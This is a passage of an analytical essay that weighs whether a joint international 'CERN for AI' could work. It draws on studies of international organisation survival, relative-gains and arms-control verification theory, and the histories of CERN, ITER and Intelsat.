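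Downs and colleagues found that many well-known agreements were shallow, in that they required little that states would not have done anyway. The SALT II arms treaty would have allowed the superpowers' total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which AI governance writers on both sides of the CERN debate often cite. Some later arms treaties required deep cuts with little enforcement, and Downs and colleagues admitted that these were awkward for their argument. But they doubted that the treaties were as deep as they looked, because the cuts were being compared with the behaviour of a Soviet political system that no longer existed.

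The argument concerned treaties that require states to reduce something harmful, such as tariffs or weapons, so it extends to joint laboratories only by analogy. It still suggests asking what the members of any lasting consortium gave up by joining. If membership never required them to share something they badly wanted to keep, the consortium's survival does not show whether they would.

### How often international organisations die

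Lists of all the organisations that states have founded, including those that no longer exist, give better evidence about the missing failures. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, compiled such a list for 1815 to 2005. She included organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Of the 561 organisations, 218 (39%) no longer existed by 2015. These had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of these had ended within two decades of their founding.

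These figures contradict the common view among scholars that international organisations hardly ever disappear. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni attributes this view partly to the habit of studying survivors. For example, scholars have written a great deal about why NATO outlived the Cold War, but very little about alliances that dissolved once the threat had faded. It is also risky to infer the causes of success from features that CERN and ITER share, because every organisation in her dataset had a formal agreement, a permanent office and a budget, and more than a third still ceased to exist.

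However, an organisation's death does not always mean that it failed. Sixty-one of the dead organisations had a successor that took over some or all of their functions, and another 40 merged with or became part of another body. Two European space organisations, for example, count as dead because they combined to form the European Space Agency in 1975, which few people would call a collapse of cooperation. The other dead organisations, about a fifth of the 561, had no formal successor.

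Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also estimated how an organisation's purpose affected its risk of ceasing to exist at any given time. Technical and scientific bodies had about 40% less risk than economic ones. Security bodies seemed to have more, but the difference was statistically significant only when she counted successions and mergers as survival. On that measure, security bodies had about 1.8 times the risk of economic ones, and technical bodies had about half. She suggests that technical organisations last because their work has low political importance and clearly benefits every member, while security organisations deal with high-stakes issues that states fight over.

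This is at best weak support for hypothesis A, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's security category consists of alliances, collective security organisations and disarmament bodies, which need not develop any technology together. Some comparisons also rest on very few organisations. The First World War ended two of 19 technical organisations and both of the security ones, and she calls these percentages hardly reliable.

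The bigger limitation is that the data include only organisations that states actually founded. They omit the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan and every other proposal that failed in negotiation. If military value mainly prevents consortia from being founded, even a perfect record of those that later collapsed would understate its effect.

Organisations were most likely to die in their first three decades, and the risk levelled off at around 50 years. CERN is 72, well past that point. The ITER Organization is not yet 20, so its survival so far is weaker evidence that it will last.

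Some organisations survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured the activity of international economic organisations from 1950 onwards. About 52% were alive and functioning, around 10% were essentially dead, and nearly 38% were what she calls zombies, which still exist but show minimal activity. Counting every survivor as a success would have given a success rate of about 90%. In a policy brief for United Nations University (2026), Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. That would identify zombies, but it can't show whether an active organisation has achieved its purpose. ITER, for example, has been very active for years but has not yet produced a plasma.

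Anyone who judges from the international bodies they have heard of will also tend to overestimate how long such bodies last. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations dissolve at considerably lower rates than minor ones, and identifies only 21 major ones that have died since 1815. This bias may matter little here, because a consortium to build frontier AI would presumably be a major organisation itself, so the lower death rate might be the right one to use.

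### What a single success proves

A supporter of a joint AI project can reply that survivorship bias doesn't matter, because one success is enough to show that joint projects can work. Geddes similarly allows that studies of hand-picked cases are ideal for working out in detail how something came about and for suggesting hypotheses, although they can't test those hypotheses.

One success proves that cooperation is possible, but only in cases of the same kind. CERN shows that a dozen European states, some of which had recently been at war with each other, could found a large laboratory for non-military research, fund it together and keep it running for more than 70 years. This refutes the claim that states can't jointly run an expensive scientific project, or that such projects always collapse when governments change. It doesn't refute the claim that states can't share a technology they think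 could decide a war, because that claim is compatible with CERN's success. Intelsat shows that states can share a technology of some strategic value, but not that they can share one that could be used to defeat or coerce a rival.

Even the right kind of success would show only that sharing a decisive technology is possible, not how likely it is to work. In the invented example, only one of the ten decisive projects succeeded. Whether a one-in-ten chance is worth taking depends on what a government loses by trying. It may justify a few months of diplomacy, but it would be reckless to make the safety of frontier AI depend on it.

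Critics who cite only the Baruch Plan, a famous failure, are also selecting a case by its outcome. The plan shows that states do not always agree to share dangerous technologies, but nobody claims that they do. Its value as evidence of how often states agree depends on how the critic chose it.

Suppose that a critic searches the ten decisive projects in the example for a failure and reports the first one found. The chance that the ten include at least one failure is practically 100% under hypothesis A and 99.4% under hypothesis B, so finding one favours A by a factor of only about 1.006. The factor would have been 2.25 had the critic picked a project without regard to its outcome and found that it had failed. If a supporter searches the same ten projects for a success, the chance of finding at least one is 65% under A and almost 100% under B, so the factor in favour of B falls from 6 to about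 1.5. To claim the full 2.25 or 6, either side would have to decide which projects to count before looking at how they ended.

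## Why states find a decisive technology harder to share

Even if decisive projects did fail more often than civilian ones, the reason might have nothing to do with military value. For example, they might just have happened to be negotiated during the Cold War. The objection therefore depends on a causal explanation as well as a pattern of failures. International relations theorists have proposed several explanations, but mostly for trade and arms control, and applying them to a joint laboratory takes some extra steps.

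### Falling behind a partner

In the 1980s, liberal institutionalists argued that international institutions could help states cooperate even though no world government enforces their promises. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misunderstood why the lack of a world government matters. States fear being cheated, but they also care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with their partner, because a partner that gains more may later become a threat. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, had earlier argued, in a passage quoted by The Open University, that even large gains for both sides don't produce cooperation while "each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities".

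Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on Grieco's article, gives his formula for the value U that a state places on a deal:

U = V − k(W − V)

A state values a deal at V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much it fears falling behind. Suppose a project would bring one partner 60 and the other 40, and both get nothing if either refuses. The partner with the smaller gain values the deal at 40 − 20k. It joins if k is 1 but refuses if k is more than 2, even though it gives up a gain of 40.

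A slightly more even split would often be enough for a deal. With k at 3, the weaker partner would accept any share above about 43 of the 100, and it would accept 50 whatever the value of k. The fear of falling behind therefore prevents a deal only when partners can't divide the benefits evenly. They can usually divide money and contracts evenly, but technical knowledge is harder. If a leading state shares its weapon designs with a state that has none, the newcomer gains far more than the leader does, and a cash payment may not make up for the leader's lost advantage.

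The formula doesn't explain why k should be high in one case and low in another. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traces the difference to the constraints states face, not to their preferences. The states in its model care only about how much they themselves end up with. If a state would lose more than it gained by going to war, its partner's larger gain does it no harm and cooperation is feasible. If the partner could turn its advantage into a profitable attack, states behave as if they cared about relative gains, and cooperation can break down.

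This is more useful for the objection than Grieco's formula because it predicts that the same governments will share some technologies and withhold others. The United States, Russia and China can build a fusion reactor together because none of them could use a larger share of the results to attack the others.

Some things are relative by nature, because what one side keeps the other cannot have. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of India accepting a status quo in which China keeps what it already holds. This may create goodwill, but India still has less than it wanted. The power to coerce a rival is relative in the same way.

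Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but have a much weaker effect with more than two competitors. Suppose a deal gives one state 40 and its partner 60, while an outsider gains nothing. If the first state compares its gain with its rivals' average of 30, the deal is worth 40 + 10k to it, where k is the weight it places on relative gains. The deal therefore becomes more attractive to this state as its concern about falling behind grows.

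However, relative gains still matter when a few states dominate. If the United States and China each regard only the other as a serious competitor, adding twenty smaller members to a consortium does little to reassure either. A research project listed by CORDIS also disputes Snidal's conclusion for public goods, which outsiders can enjoy without joining, but its only cited support is its author's master's dissertation.

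### Going it alone

A state also compares a joint project with its outside option, meaning what it can expect if it refuses and acts alone. Suppose a technology is worth 100 to whoever develops it first, and the leading state has a 70% chance of winning by itself. If it joins a project with one partner, the project is certain to succeed, and the two split the prize and the cost C equally. The leader's choices are worth:

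- going alone: 70 − C
- sharing: 50 − C/2

Going alone is worth 60 and sharing 45 at a cost of 10, but at a cost of 60, going alone is worth 10 and sharing 20. The leader switches from going alone to sharing at a cost of 40.

This explains why cost-sharing works so well for big science. A particle accelerator is very expensive, and the scientific prize for owning one alone is modest, so even a rich country may prefer to split the bill. The argument is much weaker for a decisive technology, because a leader with the odds in this example would share only if the cost exceeded 40% of the prize's value, however large the prize. It would share the €30–35 billion bill for the Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI only if it valued the prize at less than about €75–88 billion. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion. A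 government that expected AI to decide wars would probably think it worth paying for alone.

The partner, by contrast, has a 30% chance of winning alone, so it prefers to share no matter what it must give up. That may be one reason so many calls for a CERN for AI come from Europe.

Unequal terms might persuade the leader to share. If the project costs 10, the leader would do as well by taking 65% of the prize and paying half the cost as it would alone, and the partner would net 30 instead of 20. But the partner has to trust that this division will last. A state with 65% of the revenue from a satellite system can't use that share to seize the other 35%, but a state with the larger share of a decisive weapon perhaps could.

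The example so far assumes that losing the race is harmless and that a shared prize keeps its full value. Neither assumption is likely to be true of a decisive technology. The table compares three invented cases, again for a leader with a 70% chance of winning alone.

| Kind of prize | Value to each if shared | Loss if the rival wins | Cost 10: alone / shared | Cost 60: alone / shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
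| Ordinary | 50 | 0 | 60 / 45 | 10 / 20 |
| Dangerous to lose | 50 | 100 | 30 / 45 | −20 / 20 |
| Purely coercive | 0 | 100 | 30 / −5 | −20 / −30 |

If losing is dangerous but the prize keeps its value when shared, the leader should share at any level of cost. This is the best argument that decisive technologies might be easier to share than ordinary ones. If the prize is purely coercive, sharing destroys its value, and the leader goes alone unless the cost exceeds 80. It would go alone even at a loss, because staying out would let the rival win.

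Most real technologies fall somewhere between these two cases. At a cost of 10, a leader that feared losing would share only if the technology was still worth more than 35 to each partner once both had it. The economic benefits of AI could therefore make a joint project more attractive even if AI was also a decisive weapon. A smaller lead would also make sharing more attractive. With a 50% chance of winning alone, a state would rather share even a technology useful only for coercion, because it would give up no advantage and pay only half the cost. Winning alone would also be worth less if the technology might harm its own developer, as some people fear advanced AI could.

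### Inspecting a rival

Even if two rivals both prefer a joint project to a race, each has to check that the other isn't running a secret programme alongside it. Coe and Vaynman studied this problem in arms control, where states could save enormous sums by agreeing not to build weapons but rarely do. The usual explanation is that they fear cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors look wherever they liked, and fear of cheating doesn't explain why states so often refuse.

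Their answer is that inspectors see too much. In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other monitors it. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, the monitored state keeps its promise when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − c

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, which a cheating state would lose if caught. G is the cheating state's gain from the new weapons, and c is the cost of trying to build them.

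Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 20 and c is 2. For a weapon that would bring a gain of 60, monitoring needs at least a 38% chance of detecting an attempt. For a more decisive weapon that would bring a gain of 100, it needs at least an 88% chance. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

A deal must also meet a security requirement, which limits how much monitoring it can allow. Inspectors looking for banned missiles at a military base may learn how to attack the base. Beyond some level of monitoring, the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If that level gave a 70% chance of detection, the two states could agree to ban the lesser weapon, but no level of inspection would meet both requirements for a ban on the decisive one.

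In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however decisive the weapon. Military value makes agreement harder because it raises the amount of monitoring required, but it blocks agreement only if that much monitoring is unsafe. Critics who think decisive technologies are nearly impossible to share therefore need to show that inspection would expose too much.

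Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods, one of which was Iraq's dispute with weapons inspectors. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search presidential palaces where he lived. Saddam had reason to worry, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

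Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies could count ships without inspections. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military production. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material had become, which would have made its promise to defend France less credible.

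During the Cold War, the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections either. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 after American officials devised a less intrusive system. At a Soviet missile plant, for example, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

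The evidence is fairly good by the previous section's standards, because Coe and Vaynman looked at agreements as well as failures. They estimate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. But three settings can't show how often the problem prevents agreements, and the explanation relies on inferring officials' motives from the records they left.

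These cases are also about limiting weapons, which is easier for a state to accept than sharing them. A state that accepts inspectors lets a rival look at its facilities, but a full partner in a joint laboratory gives the rival's engineers its designs. If Britain wouldn't let foreigners count its stocks, it would hardly have let them help design its bombers. Putting all the work in one building would make the official project easy to watch, but members would still have to look for secret projects elsewhere.

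A neutral inspector could report only whether each state is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the problem in principle, but both sides would have to trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep out spies. New sensors could also help a state monitor its rival from outside the rival's territory. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that improved monitoring doesn't always make arms control easier, because the same information can give the monitoring state a military advantage.

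### Telling civilian from military use

How much inspection a deal requires depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost every technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so this alone can't explain why states manage to control some technologies and not others. The paper suggests two features that might explain the difference.

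Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more inspection. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one use may learn about many others, which makes each inspection more dangerous.

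Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 episodes. A count of the outcomes they list gives:

| Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | Integration | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Yes | High | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| No | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
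| No | High | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, recent drones |

States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where outsiders could tell military from civilian uses, but in only four of the 11 where they couldn't. Vaynman and Volpe call the category in the bottom row the "dead zone". Its only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification provisions.

These figures don't measure how often cooperation succeeds, because an agreement counts even if it was narrow or the victors of a war imposed it on the losers, as they did in three of the 16 episodes in the second row. Vaynman and Volpe also classified the episodes themselves. They judged that 23 strongly supported their theory, one moderately supported it, and five were neutral.

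The nuclear case matters most to the objection because it shows that states can accept intrusive inspections of a decisive technology whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty because nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept apart from other facilities, so inspectors learn little about a country's other forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear industry, but didn't mention any wider military risk. But these inspections supported a ban on acquiring weapons and didn't require the nuclear powers to share theirs.

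Space technology became harder to control as it developed. When the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, American intelligence agencies could tell scientific satellites from orbiting weapons fairly easily. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered civilian. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. The Reagan administration said that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian systems.

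Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Checking what a system is for could require access to its inner workings, and AI will probably be built into so many weapons and products that such access would expose other secrets. They suggest states might do better to set rules for how AI is used than for who may have it, although outsiders would then detect a violation only after the damage was done. Their forecast about AI does not come from the 29 episodes, and their dataset excludes technologies that merely improve other weapons, which is much of what they expect AI to do.

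### Sharing with allies

These arguments all concern partners who might fight each other. The Open University's *China and the USA* notes that relative gains may matter less to a state when its partner is less of a threat. Military value can even be a reason to share, because a stronger ally helps deter a common enemy.

Grieco's formula can express this if W stands for an outside rival's gain instead of the partner's. If a project with an ally brings a state 40 and the rival nothing, the project is worth 40 + 40k to the state. The fear of falling behind, which would make the state refuse to share with a rival, therefore makes it keener to work with its ally.

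The leading state may hesitate to share a decisive technology even with a close ally, because the ally may leak secrets, leave the alliance or become more independent once it no longer needs protection. The leading state may also go ahead alone unless the ally contributes something it needs, such as money, scientists or equipment. Still, allies have sometimes shared even nuclear technology.

The third step of the objection, that states find a decisive technology harder to share, is therefore too broad. It is well supported for rivals, especially when one has a clear lead and inspections would expose other secrets. It is much weaker for allies facing a common enemy, for whom a technology's military value can make sharing either harder or easier. Critics of a consortium limited to the Five Eyes would need a different argument, such as that the leader can manage without its partners.

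## What CERN, ITER and Intelsat kept out of the joint work

CERN, ITER and Intelsat each covered only part of a field. CERN's founders shared particle accelerators but not reactors. ITER's members are building one kind of fusion machine, while weapons laboratories have pursued another. Intelsat owned civilian satellites, but the United States ran separate military ones and tightly controlled rockets. Comparing the shared and unshared parts of each field tests the objection better than looking only at the successes, because the science, the period and often the officials were the same. If military value makes states reluctant to share, the parts they held back should be closer to weapons than the parts they shared.

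### CERN: accelerators but no reactor

Article II of CERN's convention states that "the Organization shall have no concern with work for military requirements." Some of the founders had also wanted a research reactor, but the original treaty (FCDO, 1960) limited the programme to high-energy particles.

The historian John Krige recounts in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004) that the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed at a UNESCO meeting in Florence in June 1950 that Western European countries set up regional research centres, starting with an accelerator. His model was Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which nine universities had set up together. Brookhaven was assembling a giant accelerator and was also about to start up a 10-megawatt reactor, so many European physicists assumed that Rabi was suggesting both.

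Rabi insisted that a reactor would undermine any joint European laboratory. People associated reactors with atomic power, so governments would put their national interests and their separate nuclear dealings with the United States first. He wanted Europeans to copy the way Brookhaven got rival institutions to work together, but not its reactor.

Rabi helped to found the consortium, and his account almost exactly matches the objection's claim about military value. But he repeated parts of it in interviews long afterwards, when he knew that a laboratory without a reactor had worked, so some of it may be hindsight.

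Rabi also had West Germany in mind, and named it as a possible member before it had even joined UNESCO. The occupying Allies had issued a law in April 1946 that barred Germans from building reactors or doing applied nuclear physics. Rabi knew these rules well because he had sat on the American panel whose recommendations shaped them. The French were promoting a reactor for the new laboratory, but according to Krige (2005), in *CERN's Early History Revisited*, a reactor "would necessarily exclude Germany". Krige suggests in *Isidor I Rabi and CERN* that including West Germany was Rabi's main reason for withholding official support from a reactor. The State Department wanted Germany to recover inside joint European institutions, and an accelerator laboratory would let German physicists return to research while keeping them away from military work.

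The objection is stronger if governments refused to pool reactors because each wanted the benefits for itself, since military and commercial value then made sharing harder among willing partners. If the reactor was instead dropped because of a ban on one defeated country, Germany, the episode reflects Europe in 1950 more than the difficulty of sharing in general. Even then, military value played a part, because fear of German rearmament lay behind the ban.

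American officials had recently been suspicious even of accelerators. In August 1948 the American military government refused to let scientists in Göttingen have a small one built by Siemens. Krige points out that high-energy physics had not yet separated from nuclear research, and that talk of physics made people think of bombs and reactors. Two years later Rabi proposed that Germans help run a far larger machine. Accelerators had hardly changed, but Americans now saw less danger in sharing them. In the meantime, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, which ended hopes of preserving the American near-monopoly, and Washington had come to see West Germany as a bulwark against communism.

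CERN also had strategic value, and Krige shows that American officials expected to benefit from it. The director of the National Science Foundation told a government commission in 1952 that radar, the atomic bomb and jet aircraft had all drawn on discoveries made abroad. President Truman had recently backed the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work, so it suited the US government to have Europeans continue basic research. A State Department panel that included Rabi also noted that scientific exchanges let Americans discreetly learn what their Soviet colleagues could do. These benefits all depended on open research, so sharing the research did not destroy them.

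Rabi was only partly responsible for what CERN left out. In *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005), Schopper, a former CERN director-general, replied to Krige that Rabi had essentially summarised earlier initiatives. The Europeans also disagreed among themselves about CERN's scope. According to The Scientist's *Blazing the Trail to CERN, 1949-54*, the French administrator Raoul Dautry thought a programme limited to particle physics was too narrow, and the founders merged their plans without settling such differences.

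Cost may instead explain why governments shared an accelerator but kept reactors out of the joint work. Britain and France already had their own small research reactors by 1950, whereas no Western European country could afford a giant accelerator alone. Western European states were reluctant to share nuclear reactor research in 1950, but they later shared civilian nuclear research through Euratom, founded in 1957.

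### ITER and the two kinds of fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. ITER will use magnetic confinement, in which powerful magnets hold a plasma, an extremely hot gas of charged particles, inside a ring-shaped vessel. The main alternative is inertial confinement, in which lasers crush a tiny pellet of fuel so quickly that some of the fuel fuses before the pellet flies apart. A hydrogen bomb uses a similar process on a far larger scale, with X-rays from a fission explosion compressing the fusion fuel.

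Governments at first kept magnetic fusion secret too. In the early 1950s they thought a working machine might produce enough neutrons to make plutonium for bombs. Experiments then showed how far away such a machine was. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb programme, described Soviet fusion research to British scientists in 1956. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union presented their work openly at a conference in Geneva. By the time the American and Soviet leaders backed a joint fusion project at their 1985 summit, scientists on both sides had been exchanging results for almost three decades.

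Much of inertial fusion stayed secret until the 1990s. In the method that American weapons laboratories favoured, lasers heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, filling it with X-rays that compress a fuel pellet. A hydrogen bomb works in a similar enough way that the Department of Energy did not declassify most of the method until December 1993. The largest American facility, the National Ignition Facility in California, opened in 2009. Most of its money comes from the nuclear weapons budget, and its main purpose is to help maintain the stockpile without test explosions. France has built a similar laser near Bordeaux for its own weapons programme.

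This comparison holds more constant than the one between accelerators and reactors, because both kinds of fusion use the same fuels and could in theory lead to the same power stations. States built a worldwide consortium around the kind with the weaker link to weapons. Magnetic fusion can also be compared over time, since governments opened it up only after they had stopped expecting a military benefit. But they had also stopped expecting cheap electricity any time soon, and a technology decades from practical use is also easier to share.

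Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because declassification did not lead to an inertial-fusion counterpart to ITER. European scientists proposed a civilian laser-fusion facility called HiPER in the 2000s, but governments never built it. Magnetic machines were also the more promising route to a power station when leaders chose a fusion project in the 1980s. Cost mattered too, because the United States could easily fund by itself the National Ignition Facility, which cost about $3.5 billion, while estimates for ITER exceed €20 billion.

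Before ITER's current delay, the schedule adopted in 2016 had already moved the first plasma back by five years, according to FuseNet's *ITER council confirms new first plasma date*. The table compares the 2016 schedule, as reported in Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024), with the one that ITER (2024) proposed in June 2024. The newer schedule includes a first stage of fusion using deuterium alone. Slides by Becoulet, a senior ITER manager, give most of the other dates.

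| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma | 2025 | 2033 at the earliest |
| Start of research operation | – | 2034 |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | – | 2035 |
| Magnets at full energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |

The delay to first plasma makes the record look worse than it is. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* explains that the first plasma under the old plan would have been a brief test at 100 kiloamperes, followed by years of further assembly. The new plan begins with a more complete machine designed to run at 15 megaamperes, 150 times the current. The three- and four-year delays in the last two rows are therefore a fairer measure. Becoulet attributes them to late deliveries, faulty components, problems with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic planning, none of which has to do with military rivalry.

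ITER has done much better as diplomacy. According to ITER, senior representatives of all seven members, including Russia, met at its governing council in June 2026 and reaffirmed their support, more than four years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. Europe pays almost half the construction costs, and the other six members split the rest equally, at about 9% each (ITER, 2026). ITER therefore shows that rivals can keep paying for a joint project through a serious crisis, but not yet that they can make one work. In December 2022, while ITER was still under construction, the National Ignition Facility, which one country runs for military reasons, produced more fusion energy than its lasers delivered to the target.

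ITER's slowness may have made it easier to share. A member that expects useful results in 2039 has little to lose today by letting a rival see the designs. ITER now shares knowledge with private fusion companies, which suggests that its members don't much mind others having the results. Governments would be less patient with a technology they expected to shift the balance of power within a few years, and less willing to share it.

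### Intelsat and the military satellites

The United States did not set out to keep military satellites entirely separate. According to The Space Review, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the Defense Department's plan for its own system on hold in October 1963 while officials negotiated to rent capacity from COMSAT, the American company that would manage Intelsat.

The State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* records how the plan failed. American representatives presented it in London, Paris, Bonn and Rome in March 1964, and European governments judged it a "political non-starter". Sweden and Austria, both neutral in the Cold War, reportedly said they could not join a system that reserved half its capacity for the American military.

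Some officials in Washington also opposed a shared system. Chet Holifield, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on military operations, told President Johnson that most government communications experts opposed it or had serious reservations. He doubted that sensitive military traffic should depend on a company that had to pay dividends. James O'Connell, the president's telecommunications adviser, warned that the United States would look hypocritical if it promoted a peaceful global network while its own military had nearly half of every satellite.

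Both sides suspended the negotiations in summer 1964, and the military went ahead alone. According to Lacomia's *Space Warfighter Heritage*, the Air Force launched its first seven communications satellites on 16 June 1966 and used the system in the Vietnam War. The U.S. Space Force says the full system had 26 satellites, sent up in four launches.

Military use did separate the two systems, because the partners refused to let the American military into theirs. Contrary to the objection, the United States had not refused to let them into a military system. A consortium can evidently lose members who don't want to be associated with another country's armed forces, even if the leading state is willing to share.

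The Americans were also willing to let some allies use the separate military satellites. Under *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967), officials were to encourage selected allies to use that system, normally at their own expense and only for vital security needs that commercial circuits could not meet. The aim was to discourage them from building their own systems. Britain nevertheless got its own military satellite, Skynet, which an American company built and an American rocket launched in 1969. This fits the exception for allies, since the satellites' military value made them unsuitable for an organisation open to neutral countries but did not stop the United States from sharing them with allies.

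### American limits on satellites and rockets

The same memorandum restricted help for civilian satellite programmes. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (Bundy, 1965) records that Johnson approved the original policy on 15 September 1965. Forethought's timeline describes it as a ban on launching communications satellites from the United States unless they belonged to Intelsat. Under the milder 1967 version, the United States "may decline" to provide technology or a launch if the recipient would use it in a way that conflicted with a single global commercial system. Officials were to judge each request separately and could investigate a foreign government's intentions instead of relying on its word.

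The United States was willing to let other countries connect to the network but reluctant to help them build another one. Its restrictions covered complete satellites and rockets, their components, detailed engineering drawings, manufacturing methods and launches. They did not cover ground stations, general information about how such systems worked, or ordinary scientific publications.

For civilian satellites, the stated reason was commercial and political. The United States wanted to protect Intelsat from competitors, including those run by close allies. When France and West Germany built a communications satellite called Symphonie, NASA launched it in 1974, but only after both countries agreed that it would not carry commercial traffic. This helped persuade Europeans to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. States can therefore withhold technology for reasons that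 have little to do with war, and critics who attribute every refusal to military motives overstate their case.

NASA's administrator, James Webb, wrote in April 1966 that the basic reason for restricting rocket technology was its "supporting role in nuclear weapons delivery", in a letter reproduced in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. He thought officials might be able to relax most of the controls and concentrate on a few critical items, such as advanced guidance and re-entry systems. McNamara also wanted to restrict only information that would help a country deliver nuclear weapons.

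The debate became practical when Britain threatened to leave the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), through which six European countries and Australia were building a rocket. Britain paid almost 39% of the budget and doubted it was getting value for money. American officials worried that if ELDO collapsed, its members would put the money into national missile programmes. Dutch sources told them the French military would welcome this.

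The State Department therefore considered helping ELDO, but only with rockets that burn non-storable liquid fuels. Crews have to load these fuels shortly before launch, which makes them awkward for a missile that must stand ready for months. Solid fuels and storable liquids are much better for missiles, and the department hoped its offer would draw European engineers away from them. When Vice President Hubert Humphrey asked whether steering other countries towards space programmes amounted to "positive disarmament", McNamara said it did.

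This is the closest comparison in any of the three fields, because the officials, the partner and the year are the same and both technologies are rocket engines. The officials proposed to share the one less useful for missiles. The recipient also mattered, since a senior Pentagon official singled out France, which was building its own nuclear force, as a country that should not get American rocket technology.

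Even here the motives were mixed. Rostow (1966), in *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)*, based the conditions for American help on two existing policies, one against the spread of ballistic missiles and one on foreign communications satellites. The conditions would also require ELDO's members to honour their commitments to Intelsat.

According to Forethought, Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data, but the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology, made it hard for the organisation to get technical information from military satellite systems.

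| Technology | Who could get it | Main reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits on Intelsat satellites | Any country | No limit; wider use suited the United States |
| Inventions and data from Intelsat's work | Members | They had paid for the work |
| Use of American military satellites | Selected allies | Reserved for vital security needs |
| Civilian satellites, drawings and launches | Judged case by case | Protecting Intelsat from competitors |
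| Technical data from military satellites | Subject to arms-export rules | Military secrecy |
| Solid-fuel and storable-liquid rockets | Not part of the proposed help for ELDO | Use in missiles |

### Value for influence and value for war

Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill give the strongest reply to all this in a report for Forethought. They argue that the United States could have built a global satellite system alone. It had a large technological lead, and COMSAT had ordered its first satellite before the international agreements were signed. The company raised $200 million from investors, who wanted more shares than it was selling. European governments considered threatening to set up a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They had put little pressure on the United States to include them, and it had committed itself to an international project without consulting them.

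One would normally expect a leader with such a strong outside option to go alone. The United States shared satellites instead, which supports Hadshar and MacAskill's claim that it did so because of their strategic importance.

The American records largely confirm this account of Washington's motives. A February 1964 position paper lists among US aims a system that would "reflect US political and technological leadership," global coverage and service to poorer countries. *U.S. Assistance in the Early Establishment of Communications Satellite Service* (1966) shows that Johnson directed the government to take active steps to get ground stations built in less developed countries. Grosselin also finds that three administrations put cooperation with other nations, especially newly independent ones, ahead of short-term profit.

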